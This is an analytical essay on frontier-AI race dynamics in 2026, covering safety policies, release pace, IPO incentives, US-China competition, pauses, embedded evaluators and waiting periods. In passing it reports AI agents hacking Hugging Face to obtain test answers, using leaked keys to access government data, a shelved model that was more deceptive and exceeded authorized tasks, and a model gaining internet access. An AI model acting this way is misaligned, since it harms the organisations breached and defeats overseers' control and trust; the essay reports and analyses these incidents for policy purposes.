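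The last two entries do not contradict each other, because the system card assesses one model, whereas the amendment relies on what Anthropic expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A forecast can warn of an acceleration earlier than benchmarks, which show it only after the research behind it is over, but a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models of mid-July had not crossed the threshold, although METR considered it plausible that they had. Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models, among other material, from METR's larger assessment to avoid helping its rivals.

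Reaching the threshold did not trigger a pause. The policy before February would have barred Anthropic from training or deploying models that reached it without adequate safeguards. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to pursue unconventional security research, test Claude's alignment systematically, and find more weaknesses in its safeguards than the outside hackers it pays to look for them. An outside expert must review any risk report that covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge its conclusions.

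The policy's recommendations for the whole industry go further. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue strongly that neither state-backed thieves nor its own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to these standards alone. Its promise to delay when it has a clear lead probably does not apply, because that promise requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model.

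In the filing of 10 November, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Less than three weeks later, it announced a training delay, a 14-day waiting period and limits on new releases. Amodei presented these measures as voluntary first steps towards the law he wants Congress to pass. They therefore went beyond what Anthropic's policy required, but the company was free to withdraw them. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of the policy as current.

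### Less time to test

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test OpenAI's latest models, after previously having several months. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its new framework, with the clause about competitors, shortly after such reports.

Other developers also made models available in 2025 before publishing safety documents that described how they had tested them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and released its first safety information on the model about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published its safety document in August.

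A shorter test is not always worse. OpenAI's framework relies on automated tests, supplemented by closer reviews, and a computer can run in hours tests that once took people weeks. Automation would have shortened testing even without competitors. But the company chose to use the time it saved to release sooner instead of testing more, and close rivals make that choice more likely.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 was mixed. It published the system card for Fable 5.1 alongside the model. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release on 9 November. That left Anthropic time to act on the findings, although METR had tested an early version of the model. But Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on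 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. Refusing an outside test removes a check on the company but is not in itself evidence of haste.

Thorough outside reviews take longer than the gap between model releases. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report appeared about three months later, on 8 May. METR found the report's case on automated research inadequately supported, and Anthropic prepared changes in response. METR's review of the August report, which covered the models of mid-July, came out on 5 November. By then Anthropic had released Fable 5.1, and it released Fable 5.2 four days later.

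METR's larger assessment of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, but Fable 5.2 came out 10 weeks after Fable 5.1. A review that long will usually describe a model that the company has already replaced. Even if testing takes as long as it always did, faster releases mean that each model gets less scrutiny before the next one arrives.

### Releases in autumn 2026

| Developer | Model | Released |
|---|---|---|
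| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | By 27 October |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | By 6 September |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, then shelved |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Mid-November |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon | By the end of September |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon | By 28 October, to selected users |
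| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November |
| Meta | Muse Ember | November |

Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). These releases followed a long gap earlier in the year, which fits the idea that a company hurries when it falls behind. The pattern also fits ordinary product development, in which a company spends months on a new generation and then releases several versions of it. Google opened Carbon to selected users first, which is more cautious than releasing it to everyone. The number of releases is therefore weak evidence of carelessness.

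OpenAI provided the clearest case of a company resisting competitive pressure. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

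OpenAI had good commercial reasons to release the model anyway, because Google was catching up that same month. Its decision not to is evidence against the simplest version of the race to the bottom, in which developers drop every safety standard once a rival gets close.

OpenAI's decision to hold back the model is weaker evidence of how it would handle dangers that customers would not notice. Businesses do not want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have held back such a model even if it cared only about sales. It also had its reputation to consider, since its agents had hacked Hugging Face only months earlier.

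The decision delayed OpenAI by some weeks. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but did about as well on most other alignment tests. OpenAI was evidently willing to release a model that was about as well aligned as the one it already sold. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Anthropic says its decision to hold back general releases until it has better filters against misuse has had the same effect. According to Constantin, the decision delayed some of Anthropic's launches.

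### What the stock market rewards

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares at valuations above a trillion dollars. Martin argues that the likely market reaction gave their leaders a strong incentive not to slow down for safety, even if they sincerely wanted to.

Delaying a new model could reduce Anthropic's market value by more than it reduces revenue. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) says the company filed to list on the Nasdaq on 26 October and reported half-year revenue of $16.3 billion. Investors later valued it at $1.3 trillion, about 40 times its annual revenue at that rate, and that valuation depends mostly on expected growth. Anthropic earns less than $4 billion in six weeks, and a six-week delay would lose it only part of that because customers would keep paying for the older models. But if the delay made investors even 1% less optimistic about the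 company's future, its value would fall by $13 billion.

The filing presents Claude's role in building Claude as both an advantage and a risk. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, Claude writes more than 90% of its own code. In the statement, Tegmark accuses Anthropic of boasting to investors that self-improvement is its "competitive advantage" while warning the public about extinction. Zinner reports that the filing also warns that Anthropic may lose sight of some of its own processes, which may then become hard for people to understand and control.

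The same fact can therefore alarm people and help sell a company's shares. Chan and Huamani reported METR's twofold estimate while Anthropic was preparing to go public, and an investor could read the estimate as a sign that the company was pulling ahead.

Anthropic was already offering investors an algorithm for "AI self-teaching" in 2023, before the present race, according to a leaked presentation cited by the Future of Life Institute. Going public increased the incentive to appeal to investors and made it more immediate, because share prices respond to every announcement the same day.

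Share prices also leave out much of the danger. According to Dina, Anthropic warns in the filing that "no single insurer" may be able to cover an AI catastrophe. In most industries, a company that takes more risks pays higher premiums, and its shareholders notice. If nobody can insure against the worst outcome, shareholders don't get that warning. They can also lose only what they invested, however much harm the company does to others.

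But preparing to go public also forced Anthropic to disclose more. A company selling shares to the public must tell investors about serious risks, and Anthropic revised its warning about accelerating research twice in 15 days. Zinner checked the company's newsroom and policy page and found no separate announcement that it had met its threshold, so in this case the public learned more from disclosures required by securities law than from Anthropic's own safety policy.

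On the weekend of 12 September, as leaders of the top four companies called for a slowdown, Altman said OpenAI would delay its listing because of safety concerns. The delay spares OpenAI daily scrutiny from public investors for now, but it still has private investors who want a return. Anthropic listed in November, and on the last day of that month Amodei announced the six-week training delay. Being publicly traded did not stop Anthropic from slowing down, though it had waited until after the listing to announce the delay.

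Shares in other AI companies fell in the days after the September calls, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed yet. Investors were reacting to a possible slowdown across the whole industry, not to one company falling behind another. Martin adds that AI spending could reach 2.5% of the US economy in 2027, so a slowdown that hurt the companies would probably affect the wider economy too.

This kind of pressure would remain even if the companies trusted each other completely. A joint slowdown would keep each company from falling behind the others, but it would still delay the profits that shareholders have already paid for.

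## The argument that slowing down lets China win

Even if every American developer agreed to slow down, Chinese developers could carry on. Leavy's *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026) makes this objection. Amodei, who now campaigns for a slowdown, takes it seriously. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if American laws slowed the industry.

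The argument has three premises:

1. Chinese developers are close behind American ones.
2. They would not slow down if the Americans did.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk that comes from going fast.

The conclusion that American developers must not slow down also depends on the size of the lead and the length of the slowdown, because a country that is ahead can slow down for a while and still be ahead.

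### How far behind Chinese developers are

Most estimates put the gap at four to nine months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the lower figure, from a Mozilla report. Ahmed (2026) gives the higher one in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writing in late November that export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

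Comparisons of test scores vary more. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models scored 6% lower than American ones in June, after an average gap of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But later that month, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model on Artificial Analysis' relaunched index, scored 46, about 21% lower than Claude Opus 5.5's 58. The gap may look larger on that index partly because developers cannot easily train for it.

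All these figures leave out the American companies' unreleased models, so the real gap may be wider than the public one.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet, if it behaved as badly as the one that hacked Hugging Face but was more capable. By these estimates, the danger is about as close in time as the Chinese competition.

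The first premise is therefore true if "close" means less than a year, but false if it means that any delay would put China ahead.

### Whether Chinese developers would slow down

Chinese leaders have sounded more worried about AI than the American president has. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping said on a visit to Washington in September 2026 that AI must develop under human control, whereas Donald Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity. Some Chinese scientists have gone further. At a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio and other Chinese and Western researchers signed a statement that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

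At least one Chinese developer has promised to stop under some conditions. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, signed the voluntary commitments of the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, promising not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below a threshold. The leading American companies signed too. But Anthropic has since dropped its own promise to pause, so such pledges are weak evidence that a developer in either country would stop.

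China's government seems to care more about using AI widely than about reaching recursive self-improvement (RSI) first. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that its "AI Plus" programme aims to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools, laboratories and government offices. A country with this goal loses less if someone else builds the most capable model, as long as it can soon get a good one.

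Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that the company's aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that the ultimate goal was superintelligence that improves itself. Chan adds that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both attack and defence. Chhabra (2025), who testified to the Senate for Anthropic, said that the Communist Party was mobilising vast resources to catch up with the United States and overtake it.

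Chinese companies would probably not slow down just because American ones had, but nobody has tested whether they would do so under an agreement. A Chinese official could also make the same argument about the United States. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An official in Beijing could fairly conclude from this that the Americans would not slow down either.

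### A game between two governments

Governments have options that companies lack, including sabotage and military force. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for RAND, models the United States and China as two players who can cooperate or sabotage each other's progress. The simplest version, played only once, is a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side does better by choosing sabotage no matter what the other chooses, so both choose it.

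Root then adds three complications, each of which makes the contest less stable: a breakthrough might produce a "wonder weapon", the players might meet repeatedly, and either might strike first to stop the other from succeeding. The threat of retaliation usually helps rivals cooperate when they meet repeatedly, but a wonder weapon, like the arrival of AGI in the race between companies, could end the contest before the losing side can retaliate.

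Only one addition works in the other direction. When Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, misaligned AI or the spread of the technology, the two sides may have reason to cooperate on limiting AI. This fits the models of rival companies, in which players can agree to stop only if they consider the danger great enough. The payoffs are assumptions, so we cannot tell from the paper which game the two governments are playing. But the paper shows that the second premise depends on how dangerous Beijing thinks AI is, which makes shared evidence about the danger valuable to both sides.

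### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of speed

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's two reasons for fearing a Chinese lead. Projects linked to the Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. If they avoided a disaster, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-controlled drones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei adds that powerful AI could deepen repression and perhaps make it permanent, which would make it more important for the strongest countries to be democracies. He compares a war between a country with powerful AI and one three years behind to Second World War marines fighting medieval swordsmen.

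A three-year gap is at least four times the present one, and with the other country ahead. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how a lead of a few months in AI models would become military domination. Building drones also takes minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. One country could have the best model while the other used more AI in its factories. A lead in cyberattack would be more worrying, particularly if the other side could not detect the attacks or recover from them.

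Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI may escape human control, but he assumes that China's AI will obey the Chinese government. If nobody can control the technology, the disaster is the same whether an American or a Chinese company wins the race. The incidents of 2026 show on a small scale that a country's own developers can harm it. OpenAI's agents used access keys they had found online to pull data from the US Census Bureau, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia, an American ally. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists these cases and notes that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

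The fear of losing control of AI and the fear of a Chinese lead can both be justified, so the third premise requires comparing the two risks. If a slowdown would cut the chance of losing control from 20% to 15%, and losing control would be twice as bad as a Chinese lead, the slowdown is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a Chinese lead by more than ten percentage points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the limit is five points. Nobody knows the true numbers, but a slowdown can make sense even if a Chinese lead would be harmful.

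### Spending a lead on caution

According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. A three-month delay would use up a third of a nine-month lead but three-quarters of a four-month lead. Developers can also slow down without stopping. The table shows how long each lead would last if both countries would otherwise advance equally fast.

| American lead | Americans stop completely | Americans work at half speed | Americans work at three-quarters speed |
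|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

The argument is about the United States' lead over China, not any one company's lead. If Anthropic waits six weeks while OpenAI and Google DeepMind carry on, the United States stays about as far ahead of China as before, because the three companies are nearly level. The greater risk to Anthropic comes from its American rivals. Chinese competition is therefore a reason to worry about a slowdown by the whole American industry, but a poor reason for one company to refuse to wait.

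Even the whole lead may not give developers enough time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. If American developers worked at half speed, a nine-month lead would last 18 months but delay those models by only nine. Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Under this plan, if China insisted on racing, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they had to to avoid losing.

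These calculations assume that slowing the Americans would leave Chinese progress unchanged, which is doubtful. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States, including smuggled chips, stolen secrets and distillation (training a model on the answers of a better one). Distillation can help a developer catch up but is less useful for overtaking, because there is no better model left to copy. If much of China's progress came from copying, Chinese developers might close the gap quickly during an American pause and then slow down.

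The United States could also lose its lead without slowing down. Parrack points out that an American lead means little if China can take most of it overnight by stealing a model's weights. A slowdown would give American companies time to improve their security, which might protect more of the lead than the slowdown used up.

### Chips and export controls

American export controls restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Amodei credits the controls with much of the American lead and sees them as a way to allow time for caution. In the ChinaTalk interview, he gave the example of a country that was two years ahead and spent six months of that lead on safety. Spending the same six months would use up two-thirds of a nine-month lead.

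The controls have helped produce a much larger gap in chips than in models. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that Nvidia's best AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as those of Huawei, China's leading chip designer, and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's total output of computing power in 2026 would be only 4% of Nvidia's. Chinese executives confirm that the shortage hurts. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Liang as saying in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was never money but the bans on advanced chips.

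Parrack uses this difference to argue for slowing down. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, but several companies share it, so a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Since doubling the chips does not double the speed of research, Parrack estimates that the American lab would be about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. It could therefore work at just over half speed and still progress as fast as the Chinese lab. Even with equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China in its economy and armed forces.

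The gap in test scores shrank during the first half of 2026, which is odd if American labs really have this advantage. According to The Decoder, Anthropic attributes the change to Chinese labs smuggling chips, renting computing power in foreign data centres and distilling American models. Bloomberg Intelligence instead attributes it to efficiency, because American labs spend heavily on computing power to get the best performance while Chinese labs get more out of less. Stricter enforcement would lengthen the lead if Anthropic is right, but would achieve less if the gap shrank because Chinese methods improved. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its computing power in a single project while American companies kept theirs separate.

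Anthropic has a commercial interest in controls that hold back its competitors, although this does not make the argument wrong. A more serious problem is that controls can make an agreement harder to reach. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping the controls in place. Chinese leaders might see this as a request to slow down from a country that is trying to keep China behind permanently.

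### The hotline

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to tell each other about AI accidents, but they have not agreed to slow AI development. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September 2026, in talks that did not cover chip controls. By 26 September, both sides had confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

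In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

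Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Washington had tightened its chip restrictions just before the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

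A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. It does much less to help the two countries slow down together, because each would need to know how fast the other was developing AI, and a warning about an accident does not reveal this. Each government also decides what to report. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged the US government to also use the talks to discuss moderating the speed of development. The channel at least gives the governments a place to do so, and it is evidence against the view that China will not discuss AI safety at all.

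### Whether talk of a race creates one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could be dangerous even if no country was racing. Governments that believe they are in a race have less patience for safety rules and for open discussion of how to use the technology. If the talk persuades them to start racing, developers cut corners and the risk of conflict rises. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this criticism to claims that the United States and China were racing to superintelligence. He argued that the evidence did not show China in such a race, and that American talk of a race could provoke one.

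The coordination problem described earlier suggests how this could happen. A player is careful only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will be careful too. If speeches about a race to the death lower that confidence from 70% to 60%, the player will hurry, even though neither side's goals have changed. The rival sees this and has good reason to hurry too, and each can then cite the other's behaviour as proof that it was right.

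Bauschard cites a warning from FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the American lead became permanent. A larger lead would give developers more time for safety, but if that warning is right, it would also give China a stronger reason to act.

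Those who defend the race language reply that the rivalry is real. The United States restricts chip sales, China's armed forces want AI, and each government says it wants to lead. Softer words would not change these facts, and in a true prisoner's dilemma, greater trust would not change the outcome either. But general rivalry is not the same as a race to build self-improving AI. The two countries also compete in cars and solar panels, where coming second is not a catastrophe. Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism is of the claim that they are racing to build self-improving AI, and the Chinese government's emphasis on wide use supports him. His case is weaker for Chinese companies, now that the head of Alibaba has named self-improving superintelligence as the goal.

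## How rivals tried to slow down in 2026

The leading American companies slowed some of their work in 2026. They did so one at a time, usually for weeks, and twice told the public only after they had begun. In September the heads of four of them agreed that the whole industry should slow down, but they did not say by how much.

### OpenAI's pause in August

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Their models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI has since disabled, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

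Early in August, OpenAI also paused some testing of Astra, an unreleased model, because internal results suggested a large advance in hacking ability. On 18 August it announced a broader slowdown. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, on the models it was preparing for release. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that some of that work had already resumed by the time of the announcement. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued.

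During the pause, OpenAI built a monitoring system meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, an expense that will continue after the pause. Altman wrote that the entire field would have to coordinate on shared safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

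The pause did not delay OpenAI's next product. Altman said that the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra was out by 6 September.

Some Chinese readers quoted by 刘 suspected that "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly, since nobody outside a company can tell the difference. OpenAI did have commercial problems at the time, with second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic. Such problems give a company more reason to make an excuse, but they also make a real delay more damaging.

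### The September essay

By early September, Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival developers during a staff meeting, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training can free chips for customers, so the company might have had more than one reason to want a pause.

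On 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which shares its title with the statement that employees of frontier companies had signed in July. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and let outsiders confirm that they have done so. Training and technical progress would continue.

He gave two reasons for proposing this now. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The Hugging Face incident had also shown what a badly behaved group of agents would do. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Anthropic had already disclosed similar but less severe incidents of its own.

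Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first called for one. The models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling a system that could. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers could learn from during a pause.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how three rivals responded to the essay within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after publication. Altman wrote at 12:30 p.m. New York time, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." At 7 p.m. Hassabis, who now chairs Google DeepMind, wrote that "the details need working through" but that the essay "points towards the right path forward".

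Only Altman's reply contained a promise. He called Anthropic's plan to admit independent evaluators "a great idea" and said "we will do the same", according to the fuller text quoted in *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026). Musk and Hassabis endorsed a direction but did not commit their companies to anything. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic rents a great deal of data centre capacity from Musk, which makes him a supplier as well as a rival.

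### Two more delays

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It resumed on 1 October.

During those eleven days OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said OpenAI had to weigh that ability against the risk of unauthorized behaviour. Customers want persistent agents, but persistence also helps an agent get past barriers put there on purpose.

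In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company would wait longer if its security and alignment work was not good enough by then. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

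Anthropic has also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model. This received less attention than the training delay but may do more to slow self-improvement, because staff without access can't use the model for research.

The company's shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, although they had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading doesn't show how investors would react to a longer delay.

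### What the other companies did meanwhile

Developers kept releasing new models. Anthropic released one two weeks after OpenAI announced its August pause, and Google DeepMind released another before OpenAI's September pause ended. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all released models in the month when Anthropic put off its pretraining.

These releases don't break any promise, since Amodei's version of pacing allows them, and companies had probably done most of the work on the autumn models before anyone endorsed his essay. But the releases provide no evidence that one company's pause made another slow down. Google DeepMind released models faster after Hassabis's endorsement than before it.

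The timing of the announcements made it hard for rivals to respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm holds back because it can see its rival doing the same. OpenAI disclosed its August pause when it was already partly over, and Anthropic disclosed its delay weeks after pretraining had been due to start. Rivals could watch only the September pause as it happened, and it lasted eleven days. Neither company presented its slowdown as a response to the other's.

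The promise to admit evaluators did spread within hours. Admitting them is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping a training run, which is probably why it was the first thing two rivals agreed on.

### Embedded evaluators

Anthropic's embedded evaluators will have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Their job is to check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how well aligned its models are.

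Outside evaluators embedded at a developer examine the training process as well as the finished model. Ordinary outside testing begins only when the developer hands over a model, which its staff may already have been using for weeks. Amodei compares the embedded arrangement to bank regulation, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. He calls it the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

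Anthropic committed to working with embedded evaluators without waiting for other developers, and has since begun doing so. A White House accord has recommended similar steps to the rest of the industry. It is less certain how much the evaluators can tell the public. Anthropic redacted METR's autumn assessment partly to keep information from competitors, and embedded evaluators will see even more information useful to competitors.

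Bank supervisors also answer to a government that can punish the bank. An evaluator invited by a company can report a problem but cannot make the company fix it.

### Tests that can stop a model

Amodei's second essay therefore proposes a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying one internally, and to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would carry out "rigorous, mandatory testing" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

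The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. This power would cover training and internal use as well as commercial release. Amodei wants a defined administrative procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgements, because the science of assessing these risks is immature. If a model passes every test but shows signs of recognising that it is being tested, one expert might block it and another might not, and neither could prove the other wrong. Lifland would still rather leave that decision to a government than to a company that profits from the model. To slow development, however, he favours limiting the computing power that companies may use for AI research over blocking models one by one.

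The law would also slow the pace of AI directly, by preventing companies from training or deploying models above certain levels of capability unless their safety and security had improved to match. This resembles Anthropic's old promise to pause, except that the rule would apply to every American developer, so a company that obeyed it would not fall behind its American rivals.

Amodei hopes to extend some of this abroad. He ranks possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to limit the speed of AI self-improvement would be harder still.

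### Waiting periods

A waiting period keeps a new model out of research on its successors for a set time, which guarantees people some time with each model before it can affect the next. Developers have used AI for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, and nobody wants to ban that. At the other extreme is full recursive self-improvement (RSI), which Amodei thinks no company should allow. Developers can adopt a waiting period without defining exactly where between the two the danger begins.

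Anthropic calls its own 14-day wait an experiment. Amodei suggests that the law start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen considerably. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors.

Anthropic's promise covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so its safety researchers can use the new model from the first day. If the model doubled the speed of both kinds of research, safety researchers would do 28 days' worth of work at the old speed during a 14-day wait, while capability researchers would do 14. A waiting period could therefore help safety research catch up even if it delayed the next model only slightly. That depends on the new model being as good at safety research as at capability research, and on the company giving its safety researchers enough chips.

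### What waiting costs

A company that waits keeps working with its old model, so it loses only the extra speed the new one would have provided.

Suppose the new model makes research *m* times as fast as the old one, and the company waits *W* days. In that time it does *W* days of work at the old speed, which would have taken *W*/*m* days with the new model. The wait therefore delays its research by *W* − *W*/*m* days, or *W*(1 − 1/*m*).

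| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Cost of waiting 14 days | Cost of waiting 60 days | Cost of waiting 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 2.3 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.7 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 12.6 days | 54 days | 81 days |

At a factor of two, Anthropic's 14-day wait would use up about a thirteenth of a three-month lead, and the longest wait proposed for the law would use up half. But if the law bound every competitor, none would fall behind another by obeying it.

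The value of *m* is probably closer to 1.2 than to 2 at present. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did in the past, but *m* measures the research speedup from one model to the next. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 ten weeks apart, a rate of about five models a year. If each model doubled the speed of research, research would be 32 times as fast after a year. At 1.2 per model, it would be about 2.5 times as fast, which is much closer to anything METR has measured.

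With five models a year and a factor of 1.2, the 14-day wait would set Anthropic back about 12 days a year, and a 60-day wait would set it back about 50. A 90-day wait would exceed the ten weeks between models, so the company's researchers would always be at least one generation behind its newest system.

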